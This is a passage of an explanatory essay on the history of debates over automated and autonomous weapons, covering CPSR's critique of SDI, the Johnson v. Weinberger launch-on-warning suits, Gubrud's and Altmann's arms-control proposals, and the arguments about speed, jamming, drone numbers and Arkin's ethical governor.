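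Jonathan Jacky wrote about the problem for general readers in The Atlantic in June 1985. He believes his article was the first in a popular magazine to explain that software would be a serious obstacle for SDI. He also reported for CPSR's newsletter on a debate at MIT that autumn between Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum and two computer scientists, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, who thought the software could be built. *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects Jacky's writings from these years.

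SDI's defenders had a good reply to Parnas, that engineers could avoid writing one enormous program. If each battle station in space could fight largely by itself, a fault in one would not disable the others, and engineers could test a single station far more thoroughly than the whole system. Parnas answered that the stations would fight much worse without sharing information, and that sharing it would make them one large system again, with all the same problems.

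The two sides also had different standards of success. Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and Parnas judged the software by that goal. A country will not give up its missiles because of a defense it cannot trust. Planners who only wanted to make a Soviet attack less certain to succeed could accept a defense that let some warheads through. Parnas's argument is much weaker against that aim.

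### Would it be wrong if it worked?

CPSR's members disagreed over whether the group should call military computing wrong or say only that it would not work. Finn and DuPont found that Suchman often led these discussions. Smith strongly favoured the technical argument.

Members had practical reasons to agree with him. Many organisations already said that nuclear war was immoral, but few could explain how a warning system might fail. Members could also agree about software despite their political differences. They gained credibility by criticising their own products, sometimes at the risk of losing research contracts.

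The weakness of the technical argument was that it gave DARPA a reason to ask for a larger budget to reduce the mistakes. Weizenbaum's earlier objection avoided this because it did not depend on how well computers performed.

In practice CPSR's argument combined technical and moral reasoning. The group argued that because these systems fail in unexpected situations, nobody should use them where failure would be catastrophic. That step is a moral one, but so few people would dispute it that CPSR could leave it unstated. The argument left open whether a machine that did not fail should make such decisions. CPSR also did not claim that people were reliable. In an early public statement it warned that "computer failure or human error, singly or in combination" could start a nuclear war by accident, and someone more afraid of human error might take that as a reason to automate.

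Jacky describes his 1987 book chapter on Strategic Computing as reporting the "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections" of fellow computer scientists who defended the program. *Computing, research, and war*, a milder article in Communications of the ACM, called on computer scientists to discuss openly what military money was for, without asking them to refuse it. The article grew out of a 1987 course at the University of California, Irvine, where one student admitted to not having realised how much computing mattered to the military.

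### Johnson v. Weinberger

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, with the backing of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. He asked the court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional.

Johnson made two main claims under the Constitution. The first was that a launch triggered by a warning would start a war before Congress, which has the power to declare war, could meet. The second was that the president could not delegate to a computer the power over nuclear weapons that he holds as commander in chief. At an appeal hearing in July 1985, recorded in the Ninth Circuit's *Clifford Johnson v. Caspar Weinberger* (1985), Johnson's lawyer accepted that approval by Congress would defeat the first claim. The second would still apply, however accurate the computer was.

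One judge restated the theory more clearly than either lawyer had. The judge said that if a computer could order a strike without a person deciding to, then setting up that system was itself the decision to fight, made in advance and without Congress, and asked whether setting it up didn't therefore require congressional approval. The government's lawyer, John Penrose, replied that Congress had given its approval by paying for the research and equipment. The judge was not persuaded that funding amounted to approval.

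Penrose said the issue was whether courts should be considering the policy at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens. When he suggested that a nuclear exchange might count as a limited military action because it would be limited in time, a judge answered, "It would be very limited in time for everyone".

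The judges had doubts about Johnson's side as well. One asked whether a president in 1940 would have had to convene Congress before ordering fighters to meet approaching bombers. Penrose added that a missile from a submarine off the coast could hit Washington in three minutes, and that Johnson's theory would bar the government from preparing a response. Johnson's lawyer had limited the claim to peacetime and to retaliatory missiles, so it did not cover the interceptors planned for SDI, which officials had been most open about letting computers fire.

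Johnson lost four times, and no court ruled on whether a computer may make the decision to launch. A district judge dismissed the first suit in July 1984, calling it a political question that courts were not competent to decide. The appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported. The court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts do not give advisory opinions.

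Johnson sued again, now stressing that the policy relied on error-prone computers and threatened his own life and property. Another district judge dismissed the case as a political question. In *Clifford J. Johnson v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger* (1988), the Ninth Circuit ruled that he had no standing to sue because he had shown no injury of his own. The court found the harm he feared hypothetical and "pervasively shared", and said his knowledge of computers gave him no special stake. Johnson also could not prove the existence of a policy that the government had not announced.

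His second claim also had a factual problem. In the American system, officers assess the warning and the president gives the order, so launch on warning shortens a human decision without formally removing it. That may offer little reassurance. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) writes in *The Author Responds* that the president would have less than ten minutes, with pressure from the military's nuclear command to launch if it believes the warning. Johnson's legal idea has also come up again since his case. Practice Source's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor* reports on a University of Virginia scholar who suggests that letting an autonomous system decide on self-defence may amount to delegating national security powers to a machine.

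### Byte's objection to the word "autonomous"

In January 1985, while Johnson's first appeal was pending, Phil Lemmons, the editor of the computer magazine Byte, criticised the way people had begun to talk about these weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibility* (1985), he described a school whose new computer had scheduled some students' lunch for 8:30 in the morning. Someone had forgotten to specify that lunch should be in the middle of the day, but people blamed the computer.

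Lemmons thought that the phrase "autonomous weapons" would also let generals and engineers avoid responsibility. He called such weapons "glorified booby traps". He argued that someone who digs a pit and lines it with sharpened stakes is responsible for the death of whoever falls in, and that someone who plants a time bomb murders its victims even if they were not the intended ones. He thought the same reasoning applied to an unmanned tank. If people were not held responsible, he warned, a leader might one day explain a missing continent by saying that the weapon "was in a loop".

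He also attacked Walter Mondale for suggesting in the 1984 presidential debates that the Reagan administration's programmes might hand computers decisions about the fate of the earth. He thought Mondale was either ignorant about computers or a demagogue. This was too harsh. Mondale had exaggerated by warning that computers would decide whether to start a war, but DARPA itself expected missile defence to depend almost completely on automation.

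Lemmons had much in common with Arthur Samuel, who had told Wiener that a machine's intentions are its programmer's. Lemmons also agreed with CPSR more than his tone suggests. He wrote that the hard part was for people to foresee every circumstance and write instructions for it, which is close to what Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had said about unanticipated situations. They concluded that some systems should not be used, while Lemmons declined to discuss the weapons' merits and asked only that those who deployed them answer for everything they did.

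That demand is compatible with either a complete ban or no limits at all. It may make commanders more careful with an unmanned tank, although later critics have asked whether it is fair to blame anyone for an attack that nobody could have predicted. It does little to prevent an accidental nuclear war, because there might be no court left afterward to try those responsible.

### After the 1980s

According to Finn and DuPont, SDI cost about $22 billion over eight years. Jacky notes that the space-based defence was never built. In *A Shield in Space?*, Lakoff and York (1989) judged SDI a classic case of misplaced faith in technology. The lasers, the sensors and the cost were also serious problems, and then the Cold War ended, so the fact that the defence was never built does not prove that Parnas was right about the software.

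DARPA spent over $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks. Its land vehicle followed a road near Denver at walking pace in 1985 and at about 20 km/h in 1987. This was well short of the planned 60 km/h, and DARPA soon gave up on the vehicle. The pilot's associate did not get beyond simulators. Battle management had more success, and the US Pacific Fleet used an expert system to track which ships were ready and suggest replacements.

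CPSR's membership peaked at about 3,100 in 1988–89. As the Soviet threat receded and CPSR ran out of money, it turned towards privacy and free speech online. Launch on warning continued after the campaign against it ended. As a candidate, George W. Bush said that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch", but the missiles stayed on alert.

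Progress in AI has made much of the technical case outdated. Computers now drive cars through cities, follow spoken instructions and describe camera images. The land vehicle's vision system was expected to need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, which an ordinary phone can now exceed. Borning's complaint that programs lack common sense is much weaker against systems that can handle many situations nobody specified in advance.

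Some of Parnas's doubts about large programs have held up better than others. Programmers can now prove mathematically that some important programs meet their specifications, and with AI such proofs take much less work. But the specification for a missile defence would still have to describe an attack that the enemy was free to design.

The argument that weapons cannot be tested under wartime conditions in advance still holds for nuclear war, as does Wiener's point about training. But drone makers can try a new version in combat, study its failures and send out a correction, much as engineers did with the radar in DARPA's example.

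The dispute over whether machines can be trusted to identify people as targets continued long afterwards. Suchman (2015), in *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, called the idea that target identification could be reliably automated "unfounded", except for objects such as incoming missiles. She reasoned in part that the law may require knowing whether a person is taking part in the fighting or poses an imminent threat, and that soldiers are often unsure of this themselves. These problems have little to do with the quality of cameras or software.

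The newer systems are harder to inspect and correct than those DARPA had in mind. DARPA promised that expert systems would not be "black boxes", because they could explain their reasoning and people could quickly change their rules. The systems that eventually succeeded at vision and speech learned from huge numbers of examples. They have no list of rules for an officer to read, and if one mistakes the moon for a missile, an engineer may be unable to find the line that needs correcting.

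## The arms-race argument and the first proposed ban, 1988–2004

The computer scientists who opposed Strategic Computing and "Star Wars" argued mainly that the machines would fail. Mark Gubrud, who later became a physicist, was at least as worried about machines that worked, because countries could use them to arm and fight faster than people could.

In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner it had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. Gubrud was then an intern at the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington science and security group. In his 2016 IEEE Spectrum article, *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, he accepted that human error had probably been decisive. But he also blamed too much reliance on complex automation, under time pressure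 and with uncertain warnings, which he saw as the classic way to start a war by accident.

Gubrud was studying nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, and his task was to suggest how arms control might deal with it. He decided that the job was to look for things that new technology would make possible for the first time, rather than to ban "teeny-tiny Kalashnikovs." One of his first ideas was to ban machines from making the decision to kill.

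He thought such a ban might hold because most people already disliked the idea of killer robots. He also thought time was short, because once armies saw automated killing as a military necessity, the speed and complexity of combat would put the machines beyond human control as soon as fighting began.

No known document from 1988 or 1989 records this proposal, so the only evidence for the date is Gubrud's recollection nearly three decades later. The story is plausible, but his 1997 paper on the subject does not mention such a ban.

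When Gubrud raised the idea, people mostly stared. Military people angrily denied that anyone would consider letting a machine decide when to fire and at whom. That was an overstatement, since DARPA's 1983 plan had described autonomous vehicles carrying out distant attacks. Still, the US armed forces held back for many years. They cancelled or phased out the CAPTOR mine, which launched a homing torpedo at passing submarines, and LOCAAS, a small cruise missile designed to circle over a battlefield looking for targets. Gubrud attributes this caution to worries about legality, losing control and hitting their own side.

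A 2013 poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter also gave some support to his guess about public opinion. Americans opposed autonomous weapons by two to one, and military personnel were among the most opposed.

Gubrud called the kill decision a "bright red line", but the line was clearer in public opinion than in engineering. Mines and the Phalanx were already in service in 1988, so a ban would have needed exceptions from the start.

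### Why people slow down arms races

In November 1997 Gubrud, by then at the University of Maryland, presented *Nanotechnology and International Security* at a conference in Palo Alto. The paper contains an early definition of artificial general intelligence, as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems need not be conscious or work like brains, as long as they can do jobs such as running a mine or factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle.

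Other people made the term common. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book in 2005, at the suggestion of his colleague Shane Legg. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says he did not learn of Gubrud's paper until a few years after he adopted the term.

Gubrud's central claim was that people, more than materials or technology, determine how much a country can produce and how large a war it can fight. Weapons engineers may believe the enemy is evil and work around the clock, but they still get tired, make mistakes and eventually go home. People also resist being forced to fight senseless wars or pay for pointless arms races.

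If machines replaced all these people, the limits that come from relying on them would disappear. A government could order a fully automated war machine into action "without delay or resistance". It could also copy a machine that had learned to design weapons, whereas educating a human engineer takes about 20 years. The supply of materials and energy would still set a limit, but Gubrud thought that limit would be far beyond anything in history.

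Some of the paper's own examples count against this claim. Reluctance did little to stop the two world wars, which people fought and supplied throughout. Tired workers did not limit the number of nuclear weapons either. Gubrud counted about 125,000 built since 1945, and thought the superpowers could have built several times as many without an intolerable burden. They had no reason to, because they could already destroy each other, and automating the factories would not in itself have given them one.

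The claim is more convincing for conventional forces, where numbers matter more and most ships and aircraft need trained crews. Human error slows down a weapons programme, but it can also start a war, a risk Gubrud had seen in the Vincennes incident.

### Falling behind when forces double

Cold War strategists asked whether an arms race was stable, and Gubrud used the same test. An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead in numbers or pursuing new weapons more aggressively. It is stable if rivals will match any extra effort and a small lead barely changes the balance of power, so a government has little to fear from slightly underestimating the other side.

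Gubrud expected molecular manufacturing to make arms races unstable. Molecular manufacturing, which the engineer Eric Drexler promoted in the 1980s, would use tiny programmable machines called assemblers to build things from individual atoms and molecules. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, the German physicist Jürgen Altmann (2005) compares an assembler to the parts of a living cell that read a genetic code and join amino acids into proteins. An assembler could also build a second assembler, the two could build two more, and so on until there were enough to start making weapons.

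Gubrud thought each round of copying might take as little as 15 minutes. At that rate, one kilogram of assemblers would become more than a billion tonnes in ten hours, if the materials and energy lasted that long. A complete military build-up might take about a day. He expected early versions to be slower and to need special equipment, such as vats of fluid.

The danger comes from starting late. If both sides' forces double every *T* months and one side starts *d* months after the other, the early side's advantage is

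ratio = 2^(d/T)

If forces double every month, a two-month delay leaves a country at a disadvantage of 2², or 4 to 1. If they doubled every 15 minutes, a one-hour delay would mean 2⁴, or 16 to 1. Gubrud gave the rule behind this formula, that each lost generation leaves a country at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage, but he did not write out the formula itself.

Ordinary production, by contrast, adds a roughly fixed number of weapons each month. Suppose two countries have 100 weapons each, and one starts building more weapons two months before the other.

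| Months since the first country began | Forces that double every month | Ratio | Forces that grow by 100 a month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 against 100 | 4.0 | 300 against 100 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 6,400 against 1,600 | 4.0 | 700 against 500 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 409,600 against 102,400 | 4.0 | 1,300 against 1,100 | 1.2 |

With steady production, the second country stays 200 weapons behind, which matters less as both forces grow. Its government can therefore take some time to find out whether its rival is really arming. With doubling, the ratio between the two forces never improves, and after a year the second country is 307,200 weapons behind.

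Starting on the same day would not make the race safe either, because one side's machines would probably copy themselves faster. If one country's forces double every month and the other's every 1.25 months, the faster side will lead by 4 to 1 after ten months and 16 to 1 after twenty.

Doubling has to stop when a country runs out of materials or energy. If both countries have the same resources, the first to start will reach the limit first, and the second will catch up two months later. The early lead is therefore temporary, which makes it more dangerous. Gubrud warned that a country that had secretly built up its forces might feel compelled to use its advantage before losing it.

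Gubrud doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead before a race could begin. Developing assemblers early would be extremely expensive, so even a huge national effort would probably gain a lead of only a few years, and nuclear weapons would protect other countries while they caught up. But governments would still fear a rival gaining a decisive lead, and he considered this fear the most compelling reason to expect a race.

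### Forces close enough to strike at once

Crisis stability, in Gubrud's usage, depends on whether a country would gain a significant advantage by mobilising, moving its forces forward, seizing territory or attacking before the other side does. A crisis is stable if the other side can respond in a way that cancels the gain. Missile submarines helped to keep Cold War crises stable, because an attacker could not find them all and had to expect retaliation.

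Gubrud thought huge numbers of tiny sensors would make it impossible to hide anything as large as a submarine. He also thought the oceans would fill with small armed machines from both sides, mixed together and within easy reach of each other.

A country planning a surprise attack could send its machines an encrypted order shortly beforehand to fire at the same moment. Even if the other side had programmed its machines to hit back automatically, many would be destroyed before they could use a warning. News of the attack could not travel faster than light, and processing and relaying it would add further delay.

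The attacker's advantage would grow as the build-up continued, because the machines would be closer together. In the same volume of sea, a thousand times as many machines would be about a tenth as far apart. A hypothetical torpedo travelling at 25 metres a second would need 40 seconds to reach an enemy 1 kilometre away, but only 4 seconds to reach one 100 metres away. A person might have time to contribute to a decision in 40 seconds, but hardly in 4, so adding machines would itself push people out of the decision.

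Gubrud thought the problem would be worst in orbit, where some weapons might strike at or near the speed of light. Along land borders, warning times would become very short but would not approach zero, because missiles would still have to cross the country to their targets.

This argument depends on the first strike destroying most of the victim's means of retaliation, because the attacker gains little if enough weapons survive elsewhere. Gubrud admitted that large nuclear arsenals ought to deter such an attack, but suggested several ways they might stop doing so. Assemblers could dig deep shelters for a whole population and build interceptors in almost any number, while insect-sized saboteurs could disable an enemy's missiles before a war began. But a country that feared this could also use assemblers to build millions of warheads. Gubrud was not sure whether the result would be stable,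 and doubted that commanders would stay calm enough for its stability to be tested safely.

His evidence for that doubt came from the early Cold War. Intercontinental missiles cut the warning of an attack to minutes, and planners had to assume they might not be able to launch anything in time. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's top military advisers wanted to attack Cuba immediately. The Soviet commander on the island had tactical nuclear weapons and standing orders to use them if the Americans attacked. Both sides had far more missiles in the following decades, but Gubrud thought the confrontation was less dangerous then because they had learned that neither could win.

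He concluded from this that the greatest danger comes when a powerful weapon is new. The comparison supports that conclusion fairly well, but it is weaker support for his prediction that nanotechnology would make deterrence "obsolete", since deterrence had narrowly survived the arrival of missiles.

### What Gubrud proposed in 1997

Gubrud's most urgent new proposal was a worldwide treaty on space weapons. It would ban countries from testing or placing destructive devices in orbit, and from aiming at objects in space from the ground. He also wanted governments to settle who owned the resources of space and the deep sea before anyone had the technology to seize them.

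He thought it would be hard to verify a ban on using assemblers to make weapons, but easier to check that nobody was producing enormous quantities of arms. Countries could let their treaty partners install monitoring equipment on their territory. He wanted this monitoring in place during peacetime, because a government is unlikely to accept inspectors once it fears an attack. This was politically difficult because the only natural supporters of arms control are people who fear war, and they are fewest when relations are good and an agreement would be easiest to reach.

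Gubrud also called for completing nuclear disarmament, although he had just argued that nuclear weapons might help keep the peace between countries with assemblers. He acknowledged the tension but thought it inexcusable to leave people exposed to nuclear destruction when the major powers had so little to fight over. In the long run, he hoped for a single international security system, governed by laws that countries would adopt by agreement.

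These proposals do not include a ban on machines deciding to kill. The paper mentions guns that might "fire themselves when an enemy is detected", but only as one of the gadgets that science-fiction writers enjoy inventing. Gubrud thought such gadgets would be irrelevant against an enemy who could simply blow up their owner. In 1997 he worried mainly about the quantity of weapons that automated factories could produce.

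The US military took some notice of Gubrud's work. In *Small Security*, a National Defense University paper from March 2002, Petersen and Egan quoted his conclusion about deterrence at length and took seriously his call for a common security system. They also took from him the example of self-firing guns, which they listed among the improved conventional weapons that nanotechnology could yield. A few months later, Howard's *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (2002), published in the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, called for early arms control under an "Inner Space Treaty".

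### The 2004 article and preventive arms control

Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann published the proposed prohibition in *Anticipating military nanotechnology* (Altmann and Gubrud, 2004). The article considered a future in which soldiers would fire small self-guided missiles from rifles and send out flying mini-robots as scouts. "Autonomous 'killer robots' should be prohibited", they wrote, in a passage Gubrud later quoted for IEEE Spectrum. They added that a human should make the decision whenever a weapon was to attack a target.

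Altmann had come to robots through his work on arms control. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he said that he had spent 25 years on physics research for disarmament. In 2000 and 2001 he studied the military uses of very small devices, including robots, for a group of German projects on preventive arms control.

Preventive arms control means examining a military technology during its development and, if it looks too dangerous, agreeing on limits before armies depend on it. Governments had already done this with lasers designed to blind people, and Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* later cited that precedent to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons.

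In his 2005 report, Altmann considered whether a technology would undermine existing treaties or the law of war, make arms races, proliferation or war more likely, or harm people and society. He thought armed autonomous systems would endanger the law of war, and he singled them out as a threat to military stability. He expected arms races and proliferation from every military use of nanotechnology he examined.

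Altmann recommended limits in seven areas, including a general ban on space weapons and a ten-year moratorium on altering soldiers' bodies for non-medical reasons. He wrote that armed autonomous systems should "optimally be banned", and he also recommended limits on unarmed ones. If governments would not agree to that, he wanted a person at least to make the decision to fire. This fallback is close to the strictest position in today's debate, and the ban he preferred went further.

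He also argued that the United States had the most influence over what happened next. It was spending 4 to 10 times as much as the rest of the world combined on military nanotechnology. Altmann thought that limits would serve American interests, because hostile states or terrorists could eventually use the most dangerous applications against the country. But a government that expected to stay ahead might have concluded that limits would hurt it more than anyone else.

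The drawback of acting early is that nobody knows yet which weapons will matter. Altmann wanted to ban guns without metal parts, tiny scattered sensors and nearly all mobile devices smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres. A 50-centimetre limit would cover many of the small quadcopters that armies now fly, including unarmed ones used for scouting.

Altmann's (2004) forecast for robots was fairly good. In *Military Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, a lecture abstract dated 29 June, he wrote that military uses of nanotechnology might include autonomous systems of many sizes in 10 to 20 years. Russia deployed its autonomous V2U munition in February 2025, just after that period ended.

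### What holds without assemblers

The predictions of a build-up in a single day, million-warhead arsenals and oceans full of microscopic fighters all depended on molecular manufacturing, which nobody has yet developed. The Foresight Institute, the organisation behind the conference where Gubrud spoke, still describes self-reproducing systems as "the frontier" in its history, *1989*. Kosal noted in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the predicted new class of nanotechnology weapons "remains to be realized".

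Gubrud had allowed for this, writing that information technology alone might lead to essentially the same dilemmas, because a fully automated production system can, by definition, make more of itself. He added that ordinary factories would multiply much more slowly than assemblers. The formula shows how much the slower rate matters when a country starts two months late.

| Time for forces to double | Advantage of the country that started first |
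|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 to 1 |
| 6 months | 1.26 to 1 |
| 1 year | 1.12 to 1 |
| 2 years | 1.06 to 1 |

If robots that built mines, power stations and more robots could double a country's forces every year, a rival that started two months later would be about 11 percent weaker, which would rarely decide a war. A delay of two years would again mean 4 to 1. The danger therefore depends on how long governments take to notice a build-up and respond, compared with the doubling time. Large factories are hard to hide, but a government might see them and still hesitate.

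Software can be copied much faster than hardware can be built. A country with a program that plans attacks well can run as many copies as its chips and electricity allow, perhaps within a day of finishing it, and a rival may have no way of knowing. Gubrud's argument about late starts is therefore stronger for planning, intelligence and weapons design than for producing ships and missiles.

His claim about human limits does not depend on assemblers either. Programs already do some of the analysis and planning on his list, even though arms factories still employ many people. The argument about surprise attacks requires only large numbers of cheap, fast machines stationed near the enemy, which conventional factories can build. Klare's example of uncrewed vessels trailing a missile submarine is the same problem on a small scale.

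A ban on machine kill decisions would not stop automated factories from making weapons for people to control, so an arms race could continue. But it would restore one of the limits that Gubrud thought automation would remove. If an officer can properly consider ten targets an hour, 100 officers can approve at most 1,000 attacks an hour, however many drones they have. That limit would have little effect if officers approved each target after a glance, or if an enemy ignored the ban.

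Gubrud came to see the ban as a way to slow the arms race. He later defended human control as a principle in its own right and worked with Altmann on how to verify it. But he did not think the case for a treaty depended on showing that autonomous weapons were already illegal. Gubrud (2013), in *How can we limit the threat posed by military robotics?*, pointed out that a treaty would seem unnecessary if they were. In his view, supporters of a ban needed to show only that the weapons threatened human and global security, and that some workable form of arms control could reduce the threat.

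## The case for letting weapons decide

Gubrud wanted people to keep making the decision to kill partly because they are slow. Many officers and officials see that slowness as a reason to let weapons decide. Thomas Adams, a retired US Army officer, predicted in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001) that coming weapons would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct. He expected commanders to keep only symbolic authority over machines whose decisions they could no longer follow. An army that insisted on direct control might lose to one that let its weapons decide.

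Adams offered this as a forecast more than a recommendation. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, replied that analysts had made such predictions before and that reports of humans becoming obsolete in war were exaggerated. Supporters of autonomous weapons still rely on Adams's points about speed and numbers, and they add arguments about jammed communications and soldiers' safety. These arguments justify quite different amounts of delegation to machines.

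### Speed

Speed matters most when a ship has to defend itself against missiles. Radar cannot see past the horizon, so a missile that skims the waves appears late. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile 10 metres above it, a standard approximation gives

detection range in km ≈ 4.1 × (√20 + √10) ≈ 31

A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers about 680 metres a second, so it would hit the ship 46 seconds after appearing. The crew would have less time than that to decide. Suppose they want to destroy the missile at least 10 kilometres away, their interceptor averages 1 kilometre a second, and the radar needs 10 seconds to confirm what it is tracking.

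| Seconds | Slower missile (300 m/s) | Fast missile (680 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to impact | 103 | 46 |
| From detection to 10 km away | 70 | 31 |
| From detection to the latest useful launch | 60 | 21 |
| Left for a person to decide | 50 | 11 |

In eleven seconds, an operator can press a button but cannot investigate a doubtful contact. If eight fast missiles arrive together, the operator has less than a second and a half for each.

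Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, argued in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020) that people already accept this kind of delegation, since the Phalanx gun has alarmed few people in its decades of service. A person switches it to automatic only under serious threat, presumably when only enemy missiles and aircraft are nearby. Ford thought autonomous attacks might be equally defensible in combat between underwater vehicles, or in air battles over a front line with almost no civilians in the area.

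Nobody has to decide within 11 seconds whether to strike a parked tank, so supporters of faster attacks argue instead that an army that finds and strikes targets sooner will keep its enemy off balance. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* describes the person as the limitation in such a contest, but it applies the argument only to a specific class of decisions and leaves most military work to people.

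Officers have doubts about this too. US Marine Corps doctrine holds that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation", a view close to Weizenbaum's. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes that doctrine with approval, but warns that the search for fast and accurate options may still remove people from much of the process.

### Jamming and the drones in Ukraine

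A remotely controlled weapon needs a link to its operator, and an enemy will try to cut that link. A drone that loses it can turn back, crash or keep operating alone. Klare reported in 2019 that the US Air Force was developing combat drones that could keep operating if they lost contact in dangerous airspace.

The war in Ukraine has made this an everyday problem. Both armies use small explosive drones that a pilot steers by live video from the drone's camera. Jamming is often worst near the target, and the signal also fades when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. The pilot may therefore lose control in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most.

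Autonomous homing deals with those last few hundred metres. The pilot flies towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the video link fails.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared manually flown drones with autonomously guided ones in a March 2025 report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She estimated that the manual drones succeed 10 to 20 percent of the time and the guided ones 70 to 80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, autonomous guidance cuts the average number of drones needed for one hit from nearly seven to fewer than one and a half. These are rough wartime estimates, and a hit does not prove that the pilot marked the right vehicle.

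Such drones were still rare in 2024, when about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought had AI guidance. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 more guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract.

Supporters cite these drones as proof that autonomy works in war, and there is good evidence that it works for steering. But a person still chooses the target, so most of them are semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, like a homing missile. Russia's V2U is a much better example of a weapon that decides, because it can search for targets and choose among them by itself.

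An attack in June 2025 falls somewhere in between. Ukraine's security service sent 117 drones against Russian bomber bases, and later said that drones that lost their signal could use artificial intelligence to finish the attack along a planned route. People had chosen the bases and the kind of aircraft to attack long before launch.

Both sides now also avoid radio jamming by steering drones through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, often for 10 to 20 kilometres. The cable can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range, but it lets the pilot steer until impact. Jamming is therefore a strong argument for letting a drone finish an attack that a person has begun. It supports letting the drone choose the target only where no link can reach and nobody can identify the target beforehand, as with a mobile missile launcher far behind the front.

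### Numbers and soldiers' lives

Large warships are expensive and make obvious targets. According to Klare, naval analysts think the United States might buy hundreds of robotic vessels for the price of one modern destroyer, and losing a dozen of them would matter much less than losing the destroyer. A DARPA official compared the change to replacing the kings and queens on a chessboard with pawns. The savings would shrink if each robotic vessel needed its own crew ashore.

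Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones and each finds one possible target in the same ten minutes. Flying them all by hand takes 1,000 pilots. If the drones fly themselves and a person needs 30 seconds to check each target, the checks take 500 minutes in total, so 50 people can finish them in the ten minutes. Automating the flying therefore saves 950 people, and automating the approval as well would save only 50 more.

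That makes numbers alone a weak reason to give up human approval. But the 50 people can check targets only if the drones can send them pictures, and a thousand drones sending video at once would strain even a network that isn't being jammed. The argument from numbers is therefore strongest when communications are poor.

The argument about soldiers' safety has a similar limit. Armies want robots to replace infantry and crewed vehicles in the most exposed positions, and the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that commanders have a duty not to expose soldiers to needless risks. But Strawser was defending remotely piloted aircraft, which already keep the pilot away from the fighting. Autonomy adds protection only where remote control is impossible or dangerous. Remote control is often dangerous in Ukraine, where many drone pilots work within a few kilometres of the front and the enemy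 hunts them.

### Arkin's robots without anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though he did not expect them to be perfect.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers came from a US Army mental health survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006.

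| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. About 10 percent admitted to mistreating civilians, which meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so.

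A robot does not feel anger or fear, or want revenge for dead friends. It also does not have to shoot first to protect itself, so it can approach someone who may be an enemy and wait to see whether that person attacks. Arkin added that people under stress tend to see what they expect, and he gave as an example the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew mistook it for a fighter jet. A robot could also record what the soldiers around it did and report abuses.

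Arkin designed software called an ethical governor, named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. When the weapon's other software proposes an attack, the governor checks it against rules drawn from the law of war and the orders for the mission. It blocks any attack that breaks a rule or that no order calls for. If an attack is allowed, the governor looks for a weapon and an aiming point that would limit the harm to civilians.

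The main objection is that the survey shows soldiers behave badly, but a comparison also needs data on robots. Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers wrongly harm civilians in 10 of every 1,000 attacks, 4 times from anger or fear and 6 times because they misidentify someone. A robot that feels no anger or fear would be worse than the soldiers if it made 12 such mistakes in the same number of attacks, and better if it made 5. The survey cannot show which kind of robot engineers will build.

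It also mostly measured the wrong behaviour for this purpose. Kicking a prisoner or smashing a door is a serious abuse, but a robot would not need the power to choose targets to stop soldiers from doing either. An army could also attach the governor to a weapon that a person controls, so that an attack would need approval from both the person and the software. This would provide much of the benefit Arkin hoped for without delegating the decision, except where the person has no time to decide or no communications link to the weapon.

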